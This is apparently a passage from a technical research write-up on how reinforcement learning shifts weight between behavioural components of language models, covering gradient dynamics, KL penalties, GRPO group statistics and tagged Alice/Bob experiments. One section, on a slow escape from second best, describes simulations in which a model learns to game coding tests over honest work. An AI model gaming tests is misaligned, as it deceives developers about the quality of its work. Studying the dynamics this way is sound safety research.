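| 100 | 0.6% | 97.5% | 1.9% | 51 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 168 |

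The rival's weight rises at first because both tied components take weight from the failing one. It peaks at about 9% and then falls because the leader's logit rises faster than the rival's. The rival's logit never stops rising, and its reward is never below average. Someone who watched only the rival's weight might conclude that training had begun to penalize it, even though no component earns a higher reward.

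The rival also lasts longer than the failing component. Late in training, the failing component's weight is about 1/(2t), as in the earlier case of Alice and Bob, while the rival's is about 1/(5.3√t). Cutting the rival's weight tenfold therefore means training for a hundred times as long. The rival fades slowly because amplification depends on the shortfall, which is shrinking. The shortfall's total over time grows only logarithmically, just enough to keep the ratio climbing. With m inferior components, a tied loser's weight falls as t to the power −m/(m + 1), which approaches 1/t as m grows but is always slower.

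The natural gradient preserves the ratios between tied components, so the leader keeps three times the rival's weight. The leader can approach 75% but never pass it, while the rival approaches 25%. When the failing component is down to 12%, the leader has 66% and the rival 22%, compared with 81% and 7% under the ordinary gradient. The 81% from the year-label experiment is only weak evidence for the ordinary gradient, because SFT had reproduced the intended starting weights only approximately and real training is noisy.

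A KL penalty on departures from the starting model also preserves the ratio. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable weights are proportional to w_i(0) exp(r_i/β), assuming that one can tell from a reply which component wrote it. The natural gradient reaches exactly these weights at time 1/β. Gai and colleagues prove the corresponding result for answers, that at the optimum each correct answer has gained probability in proportion to what it had before. They call this a reinforcement bias and count it among the causes of collapsing diversity. That seems too harsh a description of the optimum itself, because proportional gains preserve the ratio between correct answers. In the example, the probabilities rise from 15% and 5% to as much as 75% and 25%, which widens the gap in percentage points but leaves the second answer a third as common as the first. Their other cause, selection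 bias, does more damage. If the trainer estimates rewards from a limited sample, a rare correct answer may never appear in it and would then earn no credit.

### What chance does to a tie

The argument so far has used exact gradients, which keep two tied components equal forever if they start out perfectly symmetric. Real RL estimates the gradient from a limited number of replies, so the components don't stay equal.

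Geodesic simulated this with three actions, two of which tied for the highest reward and were equally likely at the start. The simulation used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each sampled reply with the others in its group. From the same starting point, some runs ended up mostly choosing one of the tied actions and some mostly the other, depending on which action the early samples happened to favour. The final policies varied more with small groups and large steps than with large groups and small steps.

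The update rule explains both findings. In place of w_i(r_i − R̄), the logit of component i moves by

step size × (share of the sampled replies that came from i) × (r_i − average reward of the sample)

Suppose a group of eight contains three replies from one tied component, one from the other, and four failures. The average reward is one half, so the two components' logits rise by 0.19 and 0.06 times the step size. Successful replies from both components earned the same reward, but one component now has more weight because it happened to be sampled more often. It will probably supply more of the next group too, which would extend its lead.

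The size of the luck is easy to estimate while the weights are still close to equal. Each update adds a random push to the difference between the logits, with a typical size proportional to the step size divided by the square root of the group size. Over many updates such pushes add up like the square root of their number. For a fixed amount of training, measured as step size times number of updates, the accumulated luck is therefore proportional to

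√(step size / group size)

Making the groups four times as large halves the random drift between the components, and so does making the steps a quarter of the size. But neither removes the drift, and once one component has a small lead, amplification will act on that lead.

Lochab and colleagues ran a similar test with GRPO on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started out equally likely, three runs collapsed toward one of them, one run toward the second, and one run toward the third. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, all five runs collapsed toward the output that started out most likely. The same happened when its lead was much smaller, with the probability on correct outputs split 41%, 32% and 27%. Five runs are too few to show that this would always happen with such a small lead, and with larger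 steps or smaller groups, some runs would be expected to collapse toward a different output.

They also argue that the collapse is irreversible in practice. An answer whose probability is far below one over the number of samples almost never appears, so training rarely gets a chance to reinforce it. With eight samples, an answer at 1% appears in fewer than one group in twelve. Components that share their weights across prompts are harder to lose this way, because a reply to any prompt in the batch affects the same logits. Barzdukas and colleagues trained on 32 prompts at a time with eight replies to each, so a component at 1% would appear at least once in about 92% of batches.

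Chance can separate tied components only if their replies differ in training. A sampled reply pushes logit i in proportion to q_i − w_i, where q_i is the probability that component i wrote it. If two components give every training reply the same probability, no reply is evidence for one over the other, and q_i/q_j always equals w_i/w_j. Components with equal weights then get identical pushes from every sample, while if the weights are unequal, the heavier one still gains on average. So for two motives that never show in the text, the weights before RL would matter, but chance in sampling could not break an exact tie. If the model writes out its reasoning and the motives show there, chance can separate them.

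Whether the components' weights ever stop changing also depends on whether the algorithm subtracts the average reward. GRPO and RLOO subtract the group's average, so a group in which every reply is correct produces no update. Plain policy gradient without this subtraction raises the logit of every rewarded reply, even when all replies are correct. In that case the updates average to zero, but each one still changes the weights, so they keep wandering. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove that once only correct choices remain, the expected KL divergence between an even split and the model's probabilities never decreases. This is because the divergence is a convex function of the logits, and random changes that average to zero cannot lower the average of a convex function.

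The prediction was tested on a one-layer transformer trained to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node network, with a reward of 1 for any valid path. After the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, the number of different correct paths it produced kept falling until only one remained per pair. As the variety disappeared, further training lowered accuracy on new pairs. A KL penalty preserved more of the paths but somewhat reduced training accuracy.

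No theorem yet covers the long-run behavior of sampled updates when actions tie in expected reward. *Small steps no more* proves that plain policy gradient on a bandit finds the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, but the proof assumes that no two actions have the same expected reward. Its authors believe the algorithm also works without this assumption, but leave the proof as an open question.

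## When does the highest-reward component fail to win?

Under gradient flow, a component with a higher expected reward than all the others ends up with all the weight. That result assumes unlimited training time, exact gradients and an objective that contains only reward. Real RL runs stop after a fixed number of steps, estimate their gradients from sampled replies, and often add a KL penalty. Each of these can leave a worse component with most of the weight when training ends.

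### A slow escape from second best

Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent twice, with a learning rate of 0.4, on a bandit whose three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The actions can stand for the best component, a runner-up and a poor one. The poor component starts with 94% of the weight in both runs. In one run, the best component starts with 5% and the runner-up with 1%. The other run differs only in swapping those two weights.

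| Starting weights (best, runner-up, poor) | Gradient on the best logit | Gradient on the runner-up's logit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 1%, 94% | 0.042 | 0.0075 | Close to the optimum after 100 steps |
| 1%, 5%, 94% | 0.0085 | 0.038 | More than 7,000 steps to leave the runner-up |

The gradient on each component's logit is w_i(r_i − R̄), its weight times its advantage. At the bad start the average reward is 0.149, so the best component has a slightly larger advantage than the runner-up, 0.851 against 0.751. But the mixture uses the runner-up five times as often, so the runner-up's logit rises more than four times as fast. Once the runner-up dominates, the average reward is about 0.9, and the best component's advantage has shrunk to 0.1.

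The reciprocals from the proof of concentration give the rest of the path. The best component's weight rises to about 3% while both good components take weight from the poor one. It then falls below 0.4%, where its logit climbs at a rate of only about 0.0004. The average reward stays between 0.89 and 0.91 for roughly 7,000 steps. The best component's weight equals the runner-up's around step 7,600 and reaches 90% about 170 steps later. A developer who saw such flat scores would probably have stopped the run long before that.

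Mei and colleagues also show that, with three actions, the best action's probability can keep reaching new lows only until its ratio to the worst action's probability reaches (r_2 − r_3) / (2(r_1 − r_2)), where r_1, r_2 and r_3 are the rewards in descending order. In their example, the second-best action earns 0.9 and the required ratio is 4. If that action earned 0.99, the required ratio would be 44.5, so it is harder for the policy to move away from the second-best action when its reward is close to the best.

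Geodesic simulated a version of this problem in which the runner-up is the behaviour developers want. A model can attempt coding tasks honestly, which works on 80% of them and so earns 0.8, or game the tests, which always works and earns 1.0. A third action fails and earns less than either. When honest work and gaming started out equally likely, training with exact gradients led to gaming. When gaming started out rare enough, the model learned honest work first. However, the gradient still pointed from honest work toward gaming, and with longer training the model eventually shifted to gaming.

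The delay can be very long. Suppose failure earns 0 and starts with 90% of the weight, while honest work starts with 9% and gaming with 1%. Under gradient flow, honest work has more than 98% of the weight by t = 76, where t is again the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. Gaming overtakes it at about t = 1,800, or at about t = 260,000 if gaming starts at 0.1% instead. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of gaming's starting weight and to the square of the reward gap. If the model could solve 98% of the tasks honestly, gaming would not overtake honest work until about t = 230,000, even if it started at 1%.

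So a good starting point could decide the outcome of any run of realistic length, although it would make no difference if training continued indefinitely. Starting points are less dependable when gradients are estimated from samples. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups and large steps, some starting points that led to honest work under exact gradients occasionally led to gaming, because gaming happened to appear in the first few samples.

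### What sampling changes

Exact gradients give every component some credit, however rare it is, but sampled gradients can credit a component only after it has produced a reply. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* illustrates this with a model that completes the sentence "We had a…". The word "wedding" gets a reward of 1 and "party" gets 0.5, but a party at one particular restaurant chain gets 2. If the model never mentions the restaurant, training reinforces "wedding" and makes "party" less likely, even though the best completion begins with "party".

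A rare component can go unsampled for a long time. With 256 replies per batch, for example, a component with a weight of one in 100,000 would appear about once in 390 batches, and by then training may have made it even rarer.

Surprisingly, then, the ordinary softmax gradient finds the best action even when it is estimated from samples. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proved this for a small constant learning rate, and *Small steps no more* later proved it more generally. Both proofs assume a bandit in which each action has its own logit and no two actions have the same expected reward, so they apply to components only under the same idealisation as before.

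The proofs rely on the same slowness that makes the ordinary gradient inefficient elsewhere. When the algorithm samples an action with probability w and reward R, that action's logit rises by the learning rate times (1 − w)R, so each further sample has less effect as w approaches 1. Even if the same action came up every time, the total probability of the others would fall no faster than about 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so an event with these probabilities keeps happening forever. The algorithm therefore can't sample one action forever without trying another, and the proofs then show that the best action wins.

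The natural gradient loses this protection when rewards are sampled. With exact rewards, it adds each action's reward r_i to that action's logit. A single sample gives the reward of only one action, so to be correct on average, the update divides that reward by the action's probability and adds the result to that action's logit alone. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that every action, including the worst, then has a positive chance of ending up with all of the policy's probability.

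Suppose two initially equally likely actions earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and the first few samples all happen to be the worse action.

| Consecutive samples of the worse action | Best action's probability, ordinary gradient | Best action's probability, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 14% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 15% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.36% |

Under the natural gradient, each further sample of the worse action cuts the best action's probability by more than half. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the algorithm may never sample the best action again. Multiplying the probabilities of sampling the worse action at every step gives about a 39% chance that the algorithm never samples the best action.

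The 2021 result depends on positive rewards and on an update that does not subtract the average reward, so even a mediocre reward makes the action that earned it more likely. GRPO and RLOO do subtract the average. The result still reverses the earlier comparison, in which the natural gradient was far faster with exact gradients. Mei and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns from its own samples and converges faster than 1/t risks settling on the wrong action, unless it has outside information about which action is best.

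### Groups in which every reply earns the same

In a group of g replies to one prompt, GRPO gives reply k the advantage

A_k = (R_k − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If all g replies earn the same reward, every numerator is zero, so the group produces no learning, whether the replies all failed or all succeeded. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.

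For rewards of 0 or 1, if the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the probability of such a silent group is

(1 − p)^g + p^g

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate the success rate below which most groups are silent. This threshold is 15.9% for groups of four, 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for sixteen and 2.1% for thirty-two. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold, so lowering it to match a much smaller success rate takes many more samples per prompt. At a success rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight are silent.

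Silent groups waste samples, but they don't favour the wrong component. If GRPO only subtracted the group average, its average update would still point in the direction of the exact gradient. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts on which the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, and this can change which component wins. For example, the division raises the advantage of a single success among seven failures from 0.875 to 2.65, but raises that of each success in an evenly split group only from 0.5 to 1.

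For example, half of the training questions are of medium difficulty and half are hard. Two components, Dana and Erin, have these success rates:

| Component | Medium questions | Hard questions | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 56% | 0% | 0.28 |
| Erin | 44% | 10% | 0.27 |

Dana has the higher expected reward, so the ordinary gradient favours Dana. With groups of eight replies, each revealing which component wrote it, GRPO on average multiplies the difference in success rates by about 1.87 on the medium questions and by at least 2.33 on the hard ones. Dana's lead of 0.12 on the medium questions becomes 0.22, while Erin's lead of 0.10 on the hard ones becomes at least 0.23. Erin's scaled lead is larger however the weight is divided between them, so Erin takes over.

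The example works only when the components are close in overall reward and are good at different prompts. When one component does at least as well as every other on every prompt, GRPO's division affects how fast training goes but not which component wins. Geodesic's simulations used RLOO, which leaves out the division. Geodesic expects GRPO to behave similarly, which seems right for a single task but not for a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

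### How a KL penalty keeps the old weights

A KL penalty changes the objective itself, so the highest-reward component may fail to take over even with exact gradients and unlimited time. The training algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. If no two components ever produce the same completion, the KL divergence between two mixtures of the same components depends only on their weights, and the objective is

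Σ_i w_i r_i − β Σ_i w_i log(w_i / w_i(0))

At the optimum, moving a little weight from one component to another cannot improve this sum. That requires r_i − β log(w_i / w_i(0)) to be the same for every component, which leads to the formula already used for ties:

w_i ∝ w_i(0) exp(r_i / β)

A component's final weight at the penalised optimum is proportional to its starting weight. With two components, the optimum multiplies the better one's starting odds by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. Suppose the better component starts with 1% of the weight and its reward is 0.6 higher. With β = 0.2, the factor is exp(3) ≈ 20, which raises its odds from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 5, so it ends with only 17% of the weight. With β = 0.04, the factor is exp(15), more than three million, and the better component ends with nearly all the weight. The two would have equal weight at β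 ≈ 0.13, so a modest change in β can decide which one dominates.

The update proposed in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* has the same kind of optimum. In the simplest setting, it adds each action's reward to its starting logit once and then stops, which matches the KL formula with β = 1. In the post's experiment, a tiny transformer played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own earlier moves. With PPO, it quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperation and defection. The proposed update kept a mixture of moves, but results varied between trials, and the model may have been drifting toward choosing at random.

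An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out, differs in that its optimum doesn't depend on the starting weights. For a bandit with a bonus of strength τ, Mei and colleagues give the optimum as the softmax of r/τ. With two actions whose rewards differ by 0.6 and τ = 0.2, the better action ends at 95%, whether it started at 1% or 99%. For components, the formula needs one more term, because an entropy bonus on completions also rewards variety within a component. Each extra nat of entropy in a component's replies (a nat is the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural) is equivalent to τ of extra reward. A component with varied replies can therefore beat one with slightly higher reward but less variety.

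The KL formula above is the optimum over weights alone. If training can change the model in any way, the optimum tilts each completion separately:

π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) exp(R(x, y) / β)

The result need not be a mixture of the original components. Suppose Alice starts at 1% and answers each question tagged A correctly 60% of the time, Bob always refuses, and β = 0.2. Changing only the mixture weights raises Alice to 17%, so the model answers about 10% of questions correctly. Before rescaling, the optimum over all policies multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(5) ≈ 148 and leaves the probability of Alice's wrong answers unchanged. The model then answers 47% of questions correctly, refuses 53%, and almost never gives a wrong answer. Accuracy among the replies that bear Alice's name rises from 60% to more than 99%.

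If Alice instead always knows the answer to 60% of the questions and never knows the rest, the optimal policy gives her a weight of 60% on the questions she can answer and leaves it at 1% on the others. The weights then depend on the prompt, which breaks the other assumption of the mixture model. In both cases, the policy that maximises the penalised objective lies outside the original mixture. Whether training finds such a policy depends on how easily the network can change one completion without changing others.

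### Small differences in reward, small gradients

The plateau in the three-action example did not come from sampling, since the gradients were exact. While the runner-up had nearly all the weight, almost every reply earned 0.9, and the gradient was tiny because the rewards hardly varied. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that this happens for language models in general. For each prompt, the size of the gradient is at most

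6 × (reply length) × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish while the model is doing badly. Ordinary optimisers such as Adam do not repair this, because they rescale the update for the whole batch and leave the prompts with little variation as a negligible part of it.

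In the mixture model, RL is slow to raise the weight of a rare component, even when only that component earns any reward. If a component with weight w earns 1 and all the others earn 0, the gradient on its logit is w(1 − w), which is also the variance of the reward. At a weight of 1%, this is about 0.01. With SFT on that component's replies, the gradient would be 1 − w, or 0.99, because the model doesn't have to generate those replies itself before it can learn from them.

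Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts on which the model earned low rewards with almost no variation. On NarrativeQA, which contains questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial variation in reward and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for RL and 0.05 for SFT. RL changed rewards little on the prompts where the model consistently failed, while SFT changed them more. On IMDB, which contains film reviews, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods, because most prompts with little variation already earned high rewards.

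These correlations could also reflect poor exploration, since a model that never samples a good answer cannot reinforce it. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues ran classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. On some examples, the rewarded label was not among those the network had learned to give. RL made little progress on these in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum reward. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the time RL needs grows at least as 1/σ², where σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while the time SFT needs grows at most as the logarithm of 1/σ.

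A short period of SFT before RL increased the training reward, but raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not. On NarrativeQA, SFT with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the usual examples let RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. In mixture terms, a few examples can give a good component enough weight for RL to affect it substantially. But SFT raises the weight of whichever component resembles the examples, so if several components could earn a high reward, the examples may determine which one RL favours.

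### Diversity lost before RL begins

Too much SFT can cause the opposite problem by concentrating the model's probability before RL compares the alternatives. Aphale and Liu trained versions of a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on the same 5,000 problems for 1 to 5.8 epochs (passes through the data), then gave each version 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single reply solves a problem, and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten replies does.

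| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

In all three repetitions of the experiment, the version that scored best before RL did worst during it. This heavily trained version could still solve the problems. With 64 attempts per problem, all five versions solved between 90% and 93% of them before RL, so good solutions still had small probabilities. The pattern fits a mixture in which SFT has reduced useful components to low weights, though Aphale and Liu did not try to identify any components.

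Their explanation is that the low-entropy model writes nearly identical replies, so most groups carry no signal. In one run, the pass@1 of the version trained for 5.8 epochs fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2% at step 200, the level at which 85% of groups of eight carry no signal. This explains why the model struggled to recover, but not why it got worse, because a missing gradient by itself doesn't change the weights. Aphale and Liu attribute part of the decline to leftover momentum in the optimiser and to weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, but they did not test either.

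The 85% is also probably too low. It is calculated as if every problem had the same 2% success rate, but a real set contains some problems that the model often solves and many that it never does. The formula for the share of silent groups is convex for g = 8, so spreading the success rates around the same average can only raise that share.

A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, solved 35% to 41% of problems on the first attempt before RL, far above the 8.3% threshold. Extra SFT did not harm it to a comparable degree, and every version reached a peak pass@10 of 86% to 89% during RL. This supports the idea of a threshold, but the two models differ in size and family as well as in starting success rate.

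Other work from 2025 is consistent with this. According to Aphale and Liu's summary, Kang and colleagues found across hundreds of models that more than two epochs of SFT worsened GRPO's results, and Cui and colleagues found that a model's initial entropy determines how high its performance can rise under RL.

Restoring diversity afterwards was difficult. Aphale and Liu added a KL penalty, trying only β = 0.01 and running each version once. The penalty lowered the highest pass@10 from 82% to 68% for the version with one epoch of SFT, and from 53% to 46% for the version with 5.8 epochs. They also tried label smoothing, a form of SFT that moves a little probability from each correct token to all the others. It raised pass@1 before RL to 60%, the highest in the study, but pass@10 during RL never exceeded 21%. Label smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, most of which is useless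 at any given point in a program. RL needs replies that earn different rewards, and higher entropy does not guarantee them.

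## Do trained language models behave as the model predicts?

A neural network has no separate logits for its components, so RL could change it in ways that can't be described as reweighting those components. Barzdukas and colleagues tested this by running RL on language models they had first trained to behave as mixtures of Alice and Bob. RL on questions with one tag raised the score on those questions and cut the score to zero when the same questions had the other tag.

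### Training on one tag

The main experiment used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a Google model with about a billion parameters. Both training stages used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it. The SFT stage made about 21 passes through 1,500 transcripts based on 375 questions.

To check the mixture, Barzdukas and colleagues supplied the start of the model's reply. After "I am Alice", the model learned to answer questions tagged A and refuse those tagged B, and after "I am Bob" it learned the opposite. With no opening supplied, it gave each name a probability near one half.

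The RL stage used GRPO on 480 prompts, all tagged A. A reply scored 1 if it gave the correct letter and 0 otherwise, regardless of any name it contained. Over 500 steps, the model wrote 128,000 replies. The accuracies below are averages over five random seeds, measured on 100 new questions per tag.

| | Before RL | After RL on tag A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under tag A | 40.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy under tag B | 40.4% | 0.0% |

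After RL on tag A, the model almost always introduced itself as Alice, and it refused the questions tagged B. When RL used only tag B, the model behaved as Bob, and its accuracy under tag A fell to zero. Before any of this training, Gemma got 65.1% of the questions right. RL on tag A therefore restored the model's accuracy under that tag to about its original level and taught it little or no new science.

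Almost any account of RL predicts the rise under tag A, so the fall under tag B is more informative. Separate weights for each tag would also have produced the rise, as would a mixture of Helper, who always answers, and Refuser, who never does. The three possibilities differ only under tag B.

| What RL changes | Accuracy under tag A | Accuracy under tag B |
|---|---|---|
| One choice between Alice and Bob, shared by both tags | rises to about 63% | falls to 0% |
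| A separate choice for each tag | rises to about 63% | stays at about 40% |
| One choice between Helper and Refuser, shared by both tags | rises to about 63% | rises to about 63% |

The results match the first row. Ignorance can't explain the zero, since the questions are the same under both tags. General damage from training can't explain it either, since that would have lowered the score under tag A too.

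### Other models and other components

Barzdukas and colleagues varied the experiment in several ways. The table gives accuracy before and after RL on the kind of question that earned reward and the kind that did not.

| Variant | Rewarded questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
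| Shifted answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two real question sets, no tags (Gemma 3 4B) | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
| Reasoning in English or Chinese (Gemma 4 E4B) | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

The model with 27 billion parameters fell to zero just as the smallest one did, even though a larger network has more capacity to treat the two tags separately.

The variant with shifted answers addresses the worry that refusing is too easy. In this variant, a component that should do badly gives the letter after the correct one (D when the answer is C, A when the answer is D), so it has to know the correct answer. After RL on tag A, the model got 15% right under tag B, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was evidently still using its knowledge of science. Its errors about which answer is correct account for most of the 15%. If it misjudges 35%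 of the questions and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong letters, the shift will land on the correct letter in a third of those cases, or about 12% of all questions.

The variant without tags uses two real sets of questions instead. Alice answers the science questions in ARC-Easy and refuses questions from RACE-Middle, a set of school reading-comprehension exams, while Bob does the reverse. After SFT, the model got 72.9% of the ARC questions right when the reply began as Alice, and 34.3% of the RACE questions right when it began as Bob. An equal mixture should score half of each, or 36.5% and 17.2%, which matched the measured scores exactly. After RL on RACE alone, the model scored 34.3% on RACE, the same as Bob before RL, as expected if training only made Bob more frequent. The agreement is partly luck, because the scores varied by two to three points between seeds. A score of 34.3%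 is also not far above guessing, so this variant involves much less skill than the others.

In the last variant, the replies contain no names. One component reasons in English, answers under tag A and refuses under tag B. The other reasons in Chinese and does the opposite. Barzdukas and colleagues produced the Chinese reasoning by having the model write it in English and then translate it. They ran RL on tag B with three seeds and graded only the final answer, regardless of language.

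We can check the mixture formula here against separate measurements. After SFT, English reasoning led to a correct answer on 90% of the questions tagged A, and Chinese reasoning did so on 88% of those tagged B. Otherwise the model nearly always refused. Multiplying these rates by the share of replies in each language gives the accuracy we would expect if only the mixture weights changed.

| | Replies reasoning in Chinese | Calculated accuracy | Measured accuracy |
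|---|---|---|---|
| Tag A, before RL | 40% | 54% | 55% |
| Tag B, before RL | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| Tag A, after RL on tag B | 95% | 5% | 11% |
| Tag B, after RL on tag B | 97% | 85% | 87% |

Only the third row differs noticeably from the prediction, and with a standard deviation of six points over three seeds, the difference could be noise. It could also come from classifying the language by the first characters of the reasoning, since a reply that opened in Chinese and then went back to English would count as Chinese.

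RL raised the share of Chinese by 55 points under both the rewarded tag and the other tag. This is the paper's clearest measurement of sharing, because it directly compares the choice of component under the two tags. The run included a KL penalty with β = 0.04, which was far too weak to keep the weights near their starting values. With a reward gap of about 0.87, the formula for the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of Chinese by exp(0.87/0.04), which is more than a billion.

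### Twenty components and six tags

Alice and Bob are a simple test of selection because one of them earns no reward. Barzdukas and colleagues made the competition closer by using six tags, A to F, and twenty components, one for every way of choosing three of the six tags. Each component is named after its three tags, answers prompts with those tags and refuses prompts with the other three. After SFT on 13,506 transcripts, the model spread its probability over the names, with none clearly the most likely. RL then ran for 1,000 steps on 4,800 prompts tagged A, D or F.

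If a component that answers is right with probability c, and the three trained tags are equally common, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Trained tags that the component answers | Number of components | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 (ADF) | c |
| Two | 9 | 2c/3 |
| One | 9 | c/3 |
| None | 1 (BCE) | 0 |

Concentration implies that ADF ends up with all the weight, but not necessarily quickly. If every component starts at 5%, the average reward is c/2, so the nine components that answer two of the trained tags are above average and gain weight at first. Under the ordinary gradient flow, their combined weight rises from 45% to about 51% before falling. With c = 0.6, ADF reaches 50% at t ≈ 82 and 90% at t ≈ 129. Alice, with the same success rate but only Bob to displace, went from 50% to 90% by t ≈ 11. ADF takes longer to make that climb because the next-best components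 earn 0.4, whereas Bob earned nothing.

In the experiment, the probability of ADF rose to 1. Accuracy reached about 60% under tags A, D and F and fell to zero under B, C and E. A pure reweighting lowers average accuracy on the untrained tags by exactly as much as it raises it on the trained ones, because every component answers under three tags, so moving weight between components can't change the average accuracy over all six.

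The success of ADF is also evidence that the trained tags share their weights, which the Alice and Bob experiment could not show because it trained on only one tag. Under tag A alone, the ten of the twenty components with an A in their name, including ADF, tie for the highest reward. If each tag had its own weights, RL would amplify whichever of the ten tied components happened to lead under that tag, and ADF would win under all three only by coincidence. ADF is the unique winner only if all three tags share one set of weights.

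### How far the weights are shared

Even before RL, the weights depended somewhat on the prompt. Barzdukas and colleagues measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If Alice had been slightly more probable than the other name on every prompt, the model would have scored about 63% under tag A and zero under tag B. It scored about 40% under both, with a standard deviation of only two points between seeds. So within each run, Alice must have been more probable on some prompts and the other name more probable on others.

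Adding the two scores from before RL shows whether the tag affected those odds. If the more probable name depended on the question but not on the tag, greedy decoding would answer each question under exactly one of the two tags, and the scores would add up to the accuracy of a single component. The sums are 76.8% for Qwen, 65.9% for Llama and 90.7% for the largest Gemma model. Accuracy on the rewarded tag after RL, which estimates that single-component accuracy, was 79.1%, 65.0% and 91.8%, respectively. The tag therefore seems to have had almost no effect on the name in these three models.

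Gemma 3 1B is the exception. Its two scores add up to 80.4%, but a single component got only 63.0% right, so the model must have favored whichever component would answer, though probably only slightly. In preliminary runs that sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, accuracy under tag A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as expected when Alice's weight goes from one half to one. Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding had magnified small imbalances in the mixture.

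A simplified network helps to explain why training under one tag carries over to the other. Let the log-odds for Alice on prompt x be

L(x) = θ · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a list of features that the network computes from the prompt and θ is the list of trained parameters. A gradient step that raises L(x) moves θ in the direction of φ(x), so it changes the log-odds on another prompt x′ in proportion to φ(x) · φ(x′). Say that features common to both tags contribute S to this product, and features specific to one tag contribute T. Training on tag A then moves the log-odds by S + T under tag A and by S under tag B. Two prompts that differ by a single letter should have most of their features in common. SFT also gave the network no reason to consult the tag when choosing a name. T should therefore be small, and the two tags should move almost together.

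The same calculation implies that the sharing would not survive RL on both tags. Rewards under tag A would push toward Alice, and rewards under tag B would push equally hard toward Bob. The effects on the common features would cancel, so the log-odds under the two tags would move by T in opposite directions. If T is 5% of S + T, they would move at one-twentieth the speed they do with tag A alone, but eventually the model would write "Alice" under tag A and "Bob" under tag B.

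Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, observed this kind of separation. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B arithmetic problems in a number system of eleven relabelled elements. In evaluation problems, the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a given number. In inversion problems, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model could reason forward through the operations, which suits evaluation problems, or backward from the end, which suits inversion problems, although either method can be applied to both.

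SFT used 2,048 solutions, each with a randomly chosen strategy, so the trained model also picked its strategy at random, much as the other model picked between Alice and Bob. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran GRPO on longer problems, with equal numbers of both types. They also trained comparison models that had learned only one of the two strategies.

| Strategies in the SFT data | Evaluation problems after RL | Inversion problems after RL | All problems after RL |
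|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 99.3% | 11.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.6% | 96.0% | 50.8% |
| Both | 97.1% | 94.1% | 95.7% |

If a mixture uses the same weights for every type of problem, its average reward can't exceed that of its best component, which here is about 58%. The model with both strategies reached 95.7%, so its weights must have come to depend on the type of problem. It learned to match strategy to problem within roughly 40 steps. RL also improved the strategies themselves, backward reasoning most of all, but an improvement of that size in one strategy alone could not have produced the result in the last row.

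Even when evaluation problems made up 90% of the RL prompts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, and the fraction of forward reasoning settled close to 90%. So a modest number of rewarded prompts under the other tag might have prevented the drop to zero in the Alice and Bob experiment, where RL never rewarded an answer under that tag. The comparison isn't exact, because an inversion problem looks quite different from an evaluation problem, whereas the two tags differ by one letter. By the calculation above, the weights can separate faster when the features differ more.

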